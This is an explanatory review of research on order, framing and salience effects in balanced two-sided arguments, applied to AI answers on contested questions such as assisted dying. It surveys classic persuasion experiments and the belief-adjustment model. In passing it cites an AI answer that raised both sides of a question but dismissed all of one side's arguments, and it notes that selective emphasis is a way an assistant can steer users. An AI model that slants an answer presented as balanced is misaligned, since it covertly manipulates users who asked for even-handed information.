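# Order, framing and salience effects on readers of balanced two-sided arguments

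## What a balanced answer is, and how the effect of its presentation is measured

Order, framing and salience effects are changes in readers' judgments caused by how a text presents its material rather than by the material itself. A writer who treats both sides of a question fairly still has to put one side first, word each argument and decide which points get a concrete example, and any of those choices can sway readers. Researchers have studied these effects in speeches, trials, advertisements and ballots. The effects now also matter for AI systems, which often answer contested questions by setting out the arguments on each side.

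A balanced answer is a text that gives the arguments on both sides of a question and recommends neither. For example, an AI system asked whether assisted dying should be legal might give three arguments for: adults of sound mind should be able to decide how their own lives end, some suffering near death does not respond to any treatment, and a supervised practice is safer than a covert one. It might then give three against: ill and disabled people may feel pressure not to be a burden, doctors sometimes get a prognosis wrong, and helping someone die conflicts with the purpose of medicine.

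AI companies ask for something close to this. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, uses "Should euthanasia be legal?" as its sample moral question. By default, the model should present relevant context (laws, social norms, varying cultural perspectives) without taking a stance. OpenAI reorganized the document around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

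Even if all six arguments are accurate and together cover the main considerations, the AI still has to make many choices about how to present them, including their order. If it keeps each side's three arguments together, there are 72 possible orders, because either side can go first and each side's arguments can be arranged in six ways (2 × 6 × 6).

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the sequence in which people read the same material. It is a primacy effect if readers who read the case for legalization first end up more favourable to it than readers who read it last, and a recency effect if they end up less favourable.

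Researchers use "framing" for two different ways that wording can affect readers. Equivalence framing describes one fact in logically equivalent words, such as "200 of 600 saved" and "400 of 600 die". In the assisted-dying answer, if doctors' forecasts of death within six months proved right for 80 patients in 100, the AI could accurately report either that 80 forecasts were right or that 20 were wrong. Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over others, so the alternatives don't describe the same fact. For example, an opening sentence can introduce assisted dying as a question about personal freedom or about protecting vulnerable patients. A balanced answer nearly always contains opposing emphases, because each side stresses the considerations that favour it.

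Salience is how much an item stands out from its surroundings and so draws attention. Items often stand out because they are vivid, meaning concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. An answer with three arguments on each side can still make one argument more salient, for example if the argument from suffering comes with a named woman who can no longer swallow, while the argument from pressure comes as "concerns about vulnerable groups".

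These effects overlap, since an argument at the top of a page also stands out. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, use a wider term, argument salience, for how an AI's answer distributes emphasis across arguments: how much space each one gets, where it appears, and whether the answer asserts it or raises it only to dismiss it. That suits their purpose of describing texts, but the narrower terms work better for explaining effects on readers, because an experimenter can then change the order without changing the wording. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan leave the effect on users to future work, and measuring that an answer leans to one side does not show that it influences readers.

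### Balanced answers and two-sided messages

Much of the older evidence comes from research on persuasion, which uses "two-sided" differently. In that research, a two-sided message includes the opposing side's arguments but usually still advocates one side. For example, a campaign leaflet for legalization is two-sided but not balanced if it mentions the worry about pressure on disabled people and then answers it with a list of safeguards.

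For each argument on a standard list, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan record whether an AI answer asserts it, dismisses it or leaves it out. In one of their examples, the model Grok 4 was asked whether to abolish capital punishment. Its answer raised arguments on both sides but dismissed every argument for abolition that it raised. A persuasion researcher could reasonably classify that answer as a two-sided message, but a reader who had asked for balance would have good reason to complain.

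Persuasion researchers have mostly studied whether an advocate gains by mentioning the other side at all. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 107 comparisons of two-sided with one-sided messages, covering about 20,000 participants, and found an average difference in persuasiveness of almost exactly zero. That may be useful to a campaigner, but we can infer little from it about an AI's balanced answer on assisted dying. Readers of a campaign leaflet can tell what its author wants and may discount for it. They also meet the opposing arguments in whatever form the author found convenient. And researchers measure the leaflet's success as movement toward the advocate's position, whereas a balanced answer has no such position, so a systematic push in either direction counts as an effect.

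So the older results transfer only in part. The mechanisms may well carry over, because a reader has the same memory and attention whoever wrote the text, but the effect sizes are less likely to. Experiments that present two opposed advocates one after the other, as in a trial, come closer to a balanced answer, though each half is still written by someone trying to win.

### The experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments with the same design. A researcher prepares two presentations of the same content and randomly assigns people to read one or the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in their prior opinions about assisted dying. If the groups' judgments then differ by more than chance would explain, the presentation is responsible.

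Suppose 400 people read the assisted-dying answer, 200 with the case for legalization first and 200 with the case against it first. Each then rates legalization from 0 (firmly opposed) to 100 (firmly in favour). The for-first group averages 54 and the against-first group averages 50, so there is a primacy effect of 4 points.

This result doesn't show that either 50 or 54 is the undistorted opinion. A third group that read no answer would show how far each version moved people, but not what opinion they should have reached. Every version of the answer has an order, so the design can only compare one presentation with another.

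*First Impressions* (2026) used this design to show participants an AI summary either before or after a set of user reviews. Participants' judgments followed the direction of the material more closely when the summary came first, by 0.250 on the measure of attitude and 0.221 on that of intention to buy. The AI summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Swapping two items can therefore affect one more than the other. However, the items in this experiment came from different kinds of source, unlike the two halves of a balanced answer.

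An average difference between groups can hide differences between individuals. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, avoided this problem by giving the same people several sequences of signals. Participants had to guess a hidden state from four signals of known reliability, as if judging the contents of an urn from the balls drawn. Three signals pointed one way and one pointed the other, and the conflicting signal came second, third or fourth. Only a quarter to a third of participants were affected by the order, but their reported beliefs were 25 to 57 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last. An average shift of 10 points on assisted dying could likewise mean that every reader moves by 10, or that one in four moves by 40 and the rest don't move. Most experiments with arguments cannot distinguish these possibilities, because each person reads only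 one version.

### Reading the numbers

Researchers cannot directly compare a difference of 4 points on a 100-point scale with a difference of 0.250 in another study's units. They therefore divide the difference between the two averages in each study by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings spread around their average. The result is the effect size *d*. If ratings of assisted dying have a standard deviation of 20, a 4-point difference gives *d* = 4/20 = 0.2.

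Other authors report the correlation *r* between which version people read and how they answered. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4),

so that a *d* of 0.2 is an *r* of about 0.10. O'Keefe and Hoeken translate this into IQ scores, where it amounts to 3 points, the gap between someone at 133 and someone at 136.

When the judgment is a vote or a yes-or-no answer, researchers usually report the effect in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If the invented ratings follow a bell curve, 50% of the against-first group and about 58% of the for-first group are above the midpoint of the scale. The same *d* of 0.2 therefore gives a difference of about 8 percentage points, which is a relative increase of about 16 percent. An effect can correctly be described both as a correlation that looks negligible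 and as a share of votes that looks rather large.

Every such figure is uncertain. With 200 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true average effect) around the 4-point difference runs from about 0.1 to 7.9, which barely excludes zero. Small samples are a weakness of this literature. A researcher needs about 780 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an *r* of 0.10, but the median study that O'Keefe and Hoeken covered had 161. Studies of that size miss many small effects, and a significant result from one may well be misleading.

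Pooling many studies in a meta-analysis narrows the confidence interval around the average effect, but the individual studies may still differ widely. The prediction interval reflects that variation by giving the range in which the effect in the next similar study will plausibly fall. In the comparison of two-sided with one-sided messages, the average *r* is −0.002, with a confidence interval from −0.035 to 0.030, so the average is known to be close to zero. The prediction interval runs from −0.277 to 0.273, which means that including the other side could noticeably help or harm the advocate in the next study.

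An effect can reverse in some settings even when its average is clearly above zero. Vivid messages persuade better than pallid ones by an average *r* of 0.150, with a confidence interval from 0.090 to 0.210. But the prediction interval runs from −0.168 to 0.440, so in some settings the pallid version will be more persuasive. Of the 30 message choices in the review, 28 had a prediction interval that included both positive and negative values, and the typical average was about 0.10. A single experiment in which order or vividness made a large difference is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in another text on another topic.

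O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that small effects don't prove that messages fail to persuade. The figures measure the difference between two versions of a message. If both versions of the assisted-dying answer moved readers 15 points toward legalization, the difference would be zero even though the answer had influenced readers considerably. They add that small differences can still matter at scale or in a close election.

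### Whether presentation should matter at all

The usual standard for calling these effects errors comes from probability theory. Under Bayes' rule, a person revises the odds of a claim by multiplying them by a factor for each piece of evidence. If a claim starts at even odds and each signal is right 60% of the time, each supporting signal multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each contrary one divides them by 1.5. After three supporting signals and one contrary signal, in any order, the odds are 2.25 to 1, a probability of about 69%. With arguments, each factor depends on what came before, since the force of a rebuttal depends on what it rebuts. The product of all the factors is still the same in any order, provided the order itself carries no information.

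The complaint also applies to questions that are not only about probabilities, such as assisted dying. A reader might support legalization after reading one version of an answer when they would have opposed it after reading the other. Both versions contain the same arguments, so the difference in judgment comes from something that is not a reason. Sarnoff says that lawyers could sway jurors through the order of evidence, and that news outlets could influence readers just by rearranging stories. In the 2025 document, OpenAI listed selective emphasis among the ways an assistant might steer a user, alongside psychological manipulation and concealing relevant facts.

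A decent reply starts from the proviso about order. Writers often put the most important thing first and give it the most room, so a reader who relies on position and length is using real information about what the writer thinks matters. The same OpenAI document relies on this, since under it the assistant should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and evidential support. By that standard, three arguments of equal length on each side could mislead if the evidence behind one of them were much better. But the proportions also depend on whose acceptance counts. Voters, doctors and religious bodies would probably give different proportions for assisted dying, and an AI that followed any one of these groups would look slanted to the others.

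Trusting the first argument may be a sensible habit in general, but in a balanced answer it is more justified within one side than between the two. Within a side, the AI may well have put the strongest of its three arguments first. Between the sides, a balanced answer recommends neither, so a reader who infers from the order that the first side is better has inferred a ranking that the answer does not offer. In the experiments the order of the sides is random, so it carries no information about their importance, even if readers expect it to. Readers who relied on it would be basing their view of assisted dying partly on a random draw.

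## Reading one side first or last: experiments on persuasion

In 1925 the psychologist F. H. Lund reported an experiment in which an instructor gave college students both sides of an issue, one after the other. The side presented first had more influence on their opinions, and Lund proposed a "law of primacy in persuasion". *Order of Presentation as a Factor in Jury Persuasion* (Lawson, 1968) gives the usual wording of the law, which specifies that all other factors must be equal. If the law held, an AI that always put the case for legalizing assisted dying first would give that side an advantage, however fairly it wrote the rest.

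Later experimenters could not confirm Lund's result. Much of their work came from the group around Carl Hovland, a psychologist who had studied the effects of talks on American soldiers during the Second World War. In 1953 Hovland, Janis and Kelley reviewed the experiments since Lund's and found no consistent advantage for either position. According to *The Communication*, Cohen's 1964 survey of this research, they thought Lund's setting might partly explain the difference, since a teacher addressing their own students is an unusual kind of persuader.

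Hovland's group then devoted a volume to the question, *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion* (1957). In one of its experiments, Hovland and Mandell had different communicators argue the two sides. Half of the participants received the "pro" arguments first and half the "anti" arguments, and everyone filled in an opinion questionnaire after each side. Some groups showed primacy, but most showed recency. Hovland and Mandell could only guess why Lund had found the opposite. Perhaps Lund's students were more eager to learn what they heard first, or felt bound by the first opinion they gave.

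Hovland's group tested whether stating an opinion publicly after reading one side makes people resist the other. They presented one side of a controversial issue without mentioning that the other would follow, then asked participants to write their opinions, half for publication and half anonymously. When the researchers then presented the other side, it had less influence on those who had written for publication, which is a primacy effect. Anonymous writers showed no such resistance. The researchers concluded that people who have taken a public position want others to see them as consistent and honest.

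Readers of an AI's answer rarely publish an opinion halfway through and can usually see that a second side is coming, so this cause of primacy is mostly absent. A private interim judgment, which the reader states between the first side and the second, may still matter for a different reason, which Hogarth and Einhorn tried to capture in their belief-adjustment model.

The volume also contains better evidence for primacy when both halves come from the same author, which is more like a balanced answer. Luchins wrote two blocks of information about a stranger, one describing an introvert and the other an extrovert, and varied which came first. Participants then picked adjectives for the stranger, wrote a short character sketch and predicted the stranger's behavior. The first block mostly determined their impression of the stranger, but a warning about first impressions was enough to reverse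 the effect.

However, the difference between a character sketch and a debate probably matters. Readers of a sketch assume that both blocks describe one person, so they have to explain away anything that doesn't fit their first impression, perhaps by deciding that the introvert was in an unusually good mood that day. Readers expect the arguments for and against assisted dying to conflict, so they have less reason to reinterpret the second set to fit the first.

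Practice may weaken the effect too. When Anderson and Barrios (1961) gave people a long series of descriptions, each with a favourable and an unfavourable part, primacy was striking at first and then shrank. Cohen lists several possible reasons, including boredom and growing skill at treating each description as a whole. Nearly all the other experiments tested people on one or two messages, but somebody who asks an AI about contested questions every week is more like a participant late in Anderson and Barrios's series than like one of Lund's students.

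### Delays between the sides and before the judgment

By the end of the 1950s, some experiments had shown primacy, some recency and some neither. Miller and Campbell (1959) proposed that much of the disagreement came from timing.

Miller and Campbell edited the transcript of a lawsuit for damages over a defective vaporizer, putting all the plaintiff's material in one long block and all the defendant's in another. The case suited the experiment because the students who took part knew little about it and had no prior opinion on it. Half the students got the plaintiff's side first and half got the defendant's. The second side followed either immediately or a week later, and the students gave their judgment either immediately after the second side or a week after it. This made four timing conditions, each run in both orders.

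The prediction rests on the shape of the forgetting curve. People forget fastest just after learning something, and then lose a smaller and smaller share of what is left. So if two memories are equally strong today, the older one will fade more slowly from here on. An invented curve makes the consequences easier to follow. Suppose the strength of a memory is

m(t) = 1 / (1 + t),

where t is the number of days since the person heard the material. It starts at 1, falls to 0.5 after a day and to 0.125 after a week, and after two weeks is still at 0.067. Suppose also that presenting each side takes an hour. The advantage that forgetting gives to the second side is then its strength minus the strength of the first side at the moment of judgment:

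| Gap between the sides | Wait before the judgment | Advantage to the second side on the invented curve | What Miller and Campbell found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.040 | Neither effect |
| None | One week | less than 0.001 | Primacy |
| One week | None | 0.875 | Recency |
| One week | One week | 0.058 | Neither effect |

In the third row's condition, students favoured the second side because it was still fresh, while they had forgotten much of the first after a week. LibreTexts' *Primacy and Recency Effects*, a textbook chapter, says that these students remembered far more of the side they heard last.

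The second row is harder to explain, because forgetting alone can never produce primacy. The second side is always more recent, so a delay can at most remove its advantage. After a week's wait, the hour between the two sides hardly matters, and the students should have had no preference. But they preferred the first side, so, as Cohen points out, something other than forgetting must have contributed.

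Miller and Campbell argued that the first side always has some advantage, but that recency usually hides it. If the first side gets a constant advantage of 0.05 in the invented numbers, the second side's net advantage in the four rows becomes −0.01, −0.05, 0.825 and 0.008. This gives one clear case of recency, one of primacy and two close to zero, which is the pattern they observed. The 0.05 was chosen to fit that pattern, so the match illustrates the argument but isn't evidence for it.

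Their account would also explain why earlier results were so inconsistent. Most earlier experimenters had presented the two sides back to back and tested people at once, as in the first row. Under those conditions the two forces nearly cancel, so small differences in procedure could tip the result either way. But the account is rather hard to refute, because a primacy effect that is always present and often invisible is compatible with almost any single result.

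A second difficulty is that what Miller and Campbell's students remembered did not account for their opinions. If forgetting drives recency, the students who remembered more of one side should have favoured that side. Smith likewise notes in the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects* that memory did not strongly predict persuasion. The forgetting curve predicts quite well when recency will appear, but memory itself seems to explain little of what people conclude. In Cohen's reading, going first makes a claim no easier to remember but easier to believe, because people have no opposing arguments in mind when they hear the first side but already have objections when they hear the second.

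Even the "neither" in the first row is somewhat uncertain. In a later experiment, 160 undergraduates read excerpts from a jury trial with either the defence or the prosecution first. They favoured the side they read last and remembered it better. Adding material from another trial, either between the two sides or before the judgment, made no difference, possibly because it was too short to cause much forgetting. Something specific to trials may make readers favour the side they read last.

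### Careful readers and casual readers

If two people read the same text in the same ten minutes and react to its order in opposite ways, timing can't explain the difference. Haugtvedt and Wegener (1994), in *Message Order Effects in Persuasion*, argued that the effect of order depends on how much each person thinks about the arguments. Psychologists call this elaboration, which means checking an argument against what the reader already knows, looking for objections and drawing out consequences.

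Haugtvedt and Wegener ran two experiments in which people received two opposing messages. They varied the order of the messages and the topic's personal relevance to participants, since people think harder about things that affect them. The first message had more influence on the final judgment when conditions encouraged a lot of thinking, while the second had more influence when conditions encouraged little.

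The explanation is that the effect of order depends on how strong an attitude the first message leaves. Suppose a woman whose father is terminally ill reads an answer on assisted dying that begins with the case for legalization. She thinks about each argument as she reads, so by the time she reaches the case against, she has a view and reasons for it. When the answer raises the worry about pressure on disabled people, she can counter it with something she has already worked out, perhaps that her father would be very hard to pressure. A student skimming the same answer for a seminar forms only a faint impression from the first half, which the second half easily replaces.

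If this is right, a single answer can produce primacy in some readers and recency in others. Suppose that putting the case for legalization first raises support by 6 points among careful readers and lowers it by 6 among casual ones, and the two groups are equally large. The average order effect is then zero. A researcher who reported only the average would conclude that order didn't matter, although it affected both groups. Haugtvedt and Wegener used a version of this point to explain conflicting results in the older literature, arguing that the experiments had encouraged different amounts of thinking.

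Careful thought doesn't always favour whatever came first, though. Smith also describes work by Tetlock and colleagues on how people form impressions of others. Both primacy and recency effects tended to shrink as participants became more motivated to take in all the information, for instance because they were personally responsible for a decision.

The two findings may be compatible, because people can think hard for different reasons. Someone who will have to defend a decision has a reason to weigh the second side properly, since they may be asked about it. Someone who only has a stake in the question may think hard about the first side, reach a conclusion and then use it to defend against the second. Haugtvedt and Wegener varied personal relevance, which gives people a stake but doesn't make them answerable to anyone. People who ask an AI about assisted dying are probably more often in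 that position. But the two bodies of work also used different materials, which could instead explain why their findings differ.

### Where readers expect the important argument

Order effects have so far looked like side effects of memory or attention, but Igou and Bless treated them as part of communication. In their account, readers assume that a writer has put the arguments in a meaningful order and try to work out what it means.

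"The flat is small but cheap" sounds like a recommendation, and "the flat is cheap but small" sounds like a warning, although both report the same facts. A listener takes the second half as the speaker's point. In *Inferring the importance of arguments*, Igou and Bless (2003) proposed that people hold similar expectations about longer texts, and tested this in three studies with one-sided and two-sided messages. Arguments had the most influence where participants expected the most important ones. In the two-sided messages, which gave positive and negative information about products, the later information had more influence.

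The best evidence for their explanation is that the order effect disappeared when they gave participants reason to think that the usual expectation did not apply. If fading memory or flagging attention had caused the effect, it should have persisted, because neither depends on what the reader believes about the writer's intentions. Igou and Bless (2007), in *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion*, found the same pattern and also measured how important participants thought each argument was. Order affected perceived importance, and perceived importance statistically accounted for the change in attitude. The second link is weaker than the first, because people who have come to like a product may then rate the arguments for it as important.

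If this explanation is right, order effects should depend on the type of text. Readers used to news reports will look for the main point at the top, while readers used to essays may expect replies to objections first and the writer's own view last. An AI's answer on assisted dying could remind readers of either. Igou and Bless used information about products on which their participants had no earlier opinion, so their experiments don't show which expectation people bring to an AI's account of a moral dispute, or how far that expectation would sway someone who has held a view for years.

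### When the reader already has a side

When a reader has a firm opinion, one half of a two-sided answer is the reader's own side. Some researchers have asked whether a message should put that side first or last.

Experiments on persuasion have mostly studied messages from advocates. In a study published in 1957, Janis and Feierabend gave people a pamphlet promoting civil defence that also mentioned some arguments against it. Readers were more willing to volunteer when the arguments in favour came first. Janis and Feierabend thought these arguments strengthened an inclination people already had, so they could then read some mild objections without turning against the idea. The result applies to objections that are not already on readers' minds. It would be less likely to hold for assisted dying, where most people have heard the main objections many times.

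Xu and Petty (2024) studied the more difficult audience, people who disagree with the message on moral grounds. They found that acknowledging the reader's side worked better at the end of a message than at the start. For example, people who objected to face masks on principle responded better to a message that argued for masks and then conceded a point to the objectors than to one that conceded the point first.

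However, these studies measured how open readers said they were to the opposing view, not whether they moved toward it. Readers can report being more willing to listen without changing their opinion. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) also cautions that some of the openness questions may have picked up a general liking for the message. It adds that the version with the concession at the start began "Before explaining why wearing face masks is important", which told readers where the text was heading and may have weakened the concession's effect.

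Wang and Huang (2024) found an effect in the other direction. With messages about holding classes in person during the pandemic, information challenging people's views changed their beliefs more when information affirming those views came first. They used stories for some of the material and plain exposition for the rest, which may have contributed to the difference.

Whichever result holds up, it can't give an AI a fair order for a balanced answer. Suppose Xu and Petty are right that people become more open when their own side comes last. An opponent of assisted dying would become more open by reading the case against it last, and a supporter by reading the case for it last. A single text can do this for only one of them. An AI that knew each reader's opinion could choose the order to suit, but deciding how to influence each reader is closer to what a campaigner does.

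The order can also affect feelings. *Two-sided messages in GM food news* describes an online experiment in which people read an article that gave the risks of genetically modified food before the benefits, one that gave the benefits first, or one on an unrelated subject. Readers who got the risks first reported more anger than readers of the unrelated article. This doesn't establish an order effect, which would require a difference between the two food articles, but it suggests that researchers who measure only opinions could miss some of an article's effects on readers.

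### Order within each side

Most of the 72 possible orders of the assisted-dying answer differ in how they arrange the three arguments within a side, not only in which side goes first. Researchers have studied the order of arguments within a side mainly for one-sided messages, and there too Hovland, Janis and Kelley doubted that any order is always best. They suggested opening with the strongest argument when the audience has little interest, because it catches attention. If the audience is already paying attention, building up to the strongest argument may work better, because weaker arguments are a letdown after a strong opening.

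Some arguments also depend on others. Cohen ran an experiment in which students read about serious problems with grading and about grading "on the curve" as a solution. They accepted the solution more readily when they read about the problems first. Students who read about the solution first had to work out afterwards what it was for, and by then they might have forgotten much of it. Similarly, one argument for legalizing assisted dying is that a supervised practice is safer than a covert one. A reader may find this argument weak if the answer has not yet explained that some doctors already secretly help patients die. Shuffling the arguments could therefore weaken one side more than the other.

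*The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* (2021) tested more directly whether the order of strong and weak evidence matters. In the first three of its four studies, participants read about a homicide trial and then gave a verdict. The trial had four pieces of evidence, two that strongly indicated guilt or innocence and two that did so weakly. In two of these studies, the strong items were fingerprints and a video confession, and the weak ones were DNA and eyewitness testimony. In the third, DNA and fingerprints swapped roles, so jurors' faith in DNA could not by itself explain the result. Participants returned more guilty verdicts when the last item was strong than when it was weak. The fourth study used a different trial with six pieces of evidence to test again for a primacy effect, and again found only a recency effect.

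These studies concern strength more than balance, because a weak piece of evidence is not the same as an argument for the other side. But they are relevant if an AI presents each side's arguments from weakest to strongest. The second side's best argument then ends the answer, while the first side's best argument comes in the middle, just before the opposing case. If readers react as these jurors did, this order benefits the second side, even though it looks fair because both sides follow the same pattern.

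### Which condition a short answer resembles

The findings point in different directions, but most of them come with a condition attached:

| Result | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy | Both sides together, judgment a week later | Miller and Campbell |
| Primacy | The topic matters to readers and they think hard about it | Haugtvedt and Wegener |
| Primacy | Readers state an opinion publicly after the first side | Hovland's 1957 volume |
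| Primacy | One author gives conflicting descriptions of a person | Luchins |
| Recency | A week between the sides, judgment at once | Miller and Campbell |
| Recency | The topic matters little to readers and they think little about it | Haugtvedt and Wegener |
| Recency | The last piece of evidence is strong | *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts* |
| Either | Readers expect the important arguments first, or expect them last | Igou and Bless |
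| Neither | Both sides together, judgment at once | Miller and Campbell |
| Neither | A week between the sides, judgment another week later | Miller and Campbell |
| Neither | Readers have reason to think the order means nothing | Igou and Bless |

A short answer read in one sitting is most like Miller and Campbell's condition with no delays, where they found neither a primacy nor a recency effect. The homeopathy experiments of 2026 give this some support, since the order of two opposing pieces of information made no reliable difference unless the researchers asked a question between them.

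The resemblance is imperfect, however, because Miller and Campbell used long blocks of trial transcript, while the second side of an AI's answer begins perhaps a minute after the first. On their account, the forgetting that happens while people take in the second side hides the first side's advantage in this condition, and a minute leaves very little time for forgetting. On the invented curve, the second side's gain falls from 0.040 to less than 0.001, so the constant head start of 0.05 would show up as primacy. This is not a firm prediction, since real memory can fade quickly over the first minute, but a 300-word answer could still show an order effect even though an hour of testimony showed neither primacy nor recency.

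Some readers also make up their minds later. Someone who reads the answer on assisted dying tonight and votes in a referendum next week is in the condition where Miller and Campbell found primacy. The woman with the dying father will probably read more carefully than the student with the seminar. Based on Haugtvedt and Wegener's results, the same answer would then sway her toward its first half and the student toward its second.

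## How a reader updates from one argument to the next: the belief-adjustment model

A reader who remembers every word can still end up closer to whichever side came last, which Miller and Campbell's explanation of recency by forgetting doesn't cover. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 paper *Order effects in belief updating* describes one way this could happen. In their belief-adjustment model, a reader keeps a running opinion and revises it after each argument. The current opinion is an anchor, and how far the next argument moves it depends on where it already stands.

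The model consists of one equation:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R].

Suppose a woman is reading the answer on assisted dying. S is her confidence that legalization would be right, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). S_(k−1) is her confidence just before she reads argument x_k, and S_k is her confidence just after. s(x_k) is how strong she finds the argument, which may differ from how strong another reader would find it. She compares that strength with a reference point, R. The weight w_k, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the difference carries over into her confidence.

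Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, use a simple version in which R is 0 and strengths run from −1 to 1. Arguments for legalization then raise her confidence, and arguments against lower it. Order matters because of the rule for the weight:

- for an argument against, w_k = α × S_(k−1);
- for an argument in favour, w_k = β × (1 − S_(k−1)).

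The constants α and β, also between 0 and 1, measure the reader's sensitivity to negative and positive arguments, respectively. If both are 1, an argument of strength −0.6 removes 60% of her current confidence, while an argument of +0.6 closes 60% of the gap between her confidence and certainty. The more confident she already is, the more a negative argument lowers her confidence and the less a positive one raises it. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, call this a contrast or surprise effect.

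### Why equal arguments don't cancel out

Let the woman start undecided at 0.5, with full sensitivity, and read one argument of strength +0.6 and one of −0.6:

| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The two arguments are equally strong, but the reader's confidence in legalization ends up 0.36 higher when the argument for it comes last. The argument against lowers her confidence by 0.30 if she reads it first and by 0.48 if she reads it second, because by then she has more confidence to lose.

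The size of the effect follows a simple rule. Write a for the strength of the argument in favour, b for the strength of the argument against (ignoring its minus sign) and S for the starting belief. The final belief is then

- for, then against: S(1 − a)(1 − b) + a(1 − b);
- against, then for: S(1 − a)(1 − b) + a.

The difference is a × b, or 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 in the example. It doesn't depend on the starting belief, so a firm supporter at 0.9 and a firm opponent at 0.1 should show the same order effect as someone undecided. That is hard to believe unless people with firm opinions also have lower sensitivity, which the model allows. With sensitivities α and β below 1, the difference becomes α × β × a × b, so halving both from 1 to 0.5 reduces it from 0.36 to 0.09.

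The same arithmetic applies to a full answer. If each of the six arguments on assisted dying has a strength of 0.3 and each side's three are kept together, an undecided reader with full sensitivity ends at 0.28 when the case against comes last and at 0.72 when the case for comes last. If the answer alternates between the sides, the corresponding final beliefs are 0.42 and 0.58. Alternating reduces the order effect from 0.43 to 0.16, but the reader still ends up favoring whichever side comes last.

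Two arguments on the same side should produce no order effect. Each closes a fraction of the remaining gap, and closing 60% and then 30% leaves the same gap as closing 30% and then 60%. Ibrahim and Shehata give the model's predictions as strong recency for mixed information and no order effect for consistent information. Accounting researchers took an early interest in these predictions because auditors revise their view of a company's books as documents come in. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied an earlier statement of the model to auditing.

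### Tests of the contrast rule

Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) tested both predictions in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. When the evidence conflicted, participants showed recency, and the effect was larger when the two pieces of evidence were further apart in value. The multiplication rule implies the same pattern, since two opposing arguments of strength 0.2 should produce an effect of only 0.04. Participants still showed recency after training designed to help them understand the task fully and assess the evidence better, so misunderstanding the task is unlikely to be the main cause.

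The prediction about consistent evidence was less accurate. When the same people judged several pairs of items, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on how much the two items differed, even if both supported the same side. A strong argument followed by a weak one on the same side left people less convinced than the reverse order.

A second version of the model in Hogarth and Einhorn's paper can produce this result. Here the reference point R is the reader's current belief, and s(x_k) is the level of belief that the argument alone would justify, from 0 to 1. Suppose two arguments for legalization would justify 0.9 and 0.6, and the woman again starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. If she reads the strong one first, she rises to 0.70. The weak one justifies less than she now believes, so she drops to 0.63. If she reads the weak one first, she rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. This version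 would also fit the mock jurors who convicted more often when the last piece of evidence was strong.

Having two versions lets the model cover more results but makes it harder to refute. Hogarth and Einhorn called the first way of reading evidence "evaluation" and the second "estimation", and experimenters often can't tell which one people are using. In *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, participants made a series of risky decisions about inflating balloons, and the researchers concluded that participants could have used both. The sensitivities cause a similar problem. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) complain that the model attributes them to individual differences that nobody can identify.

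Wang and colleagues suspected that order effects depend on how confident people are in their existing beliefs. They asked 140 undergraduates to play the commander of a naval ship and judge, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether an approaching aircraft was friendly. Each student learned whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and whether it had answered a warning. Before practice, students averaged 41.9 when the reassuring clue came first and 50.8 when it came last, a recency effect of about 9 points. They then did four blocks of 36 practice trials, learning the aircraft's true identity after each trial. By the third block, the recency effect had disappeared.

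Other experiments with similar tasks did not find this. In *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, people still showed order effects after correctly learning most of the frequencies. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reports three more experiments, in which participants classified planes as hostile or commercial from two clues. The results mostly agreed with Hogarth and Einhorn's predictions. At best, practice with feedback sometimes removes recency. Readers of an answer on assisted dying get no such feedback, because nobody can tell them afterwards which side was right.

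Another difficulty is that a weak argument sometimes makes people less favourable to the side it supports. This should be impossible when R is 0, because a positive argument can then only raise belief. Barnett and colleagues studied this effect with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wanted the judge to conclude that the sticks averaged more than five inches, the other that they averaged less, and each could reveal one stick. The 723 participants first said which stick they expected a contestant to show and then acted as judge.

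About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When the first contestant revealed a stick only one inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, these participants gave that side an average of 34.7 out of 100, below the neutral 50. The remaining third did not expect contestants to show their strongest stick and gave that side an average of 50.1. The first group apparently reasoned that a contestant with a better stick would have shown it.

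A balanced answer could have a similar effect. If the only argument it gives against legalization is that the paperwork would be slow, a reader who trusts the AI to give each side's best case may conclude that opponents have no better argument. The argument would then help the case for legalization, wherever it appeared in the answer.

### One judgment at the end

Many readers don't revise their opinion after every argument. They read to the end and then decide. Hogarth and Einhorn called this the end-of-sequence process, in contrast to the step-by-step process, and described it with a single adjustment:

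S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R].

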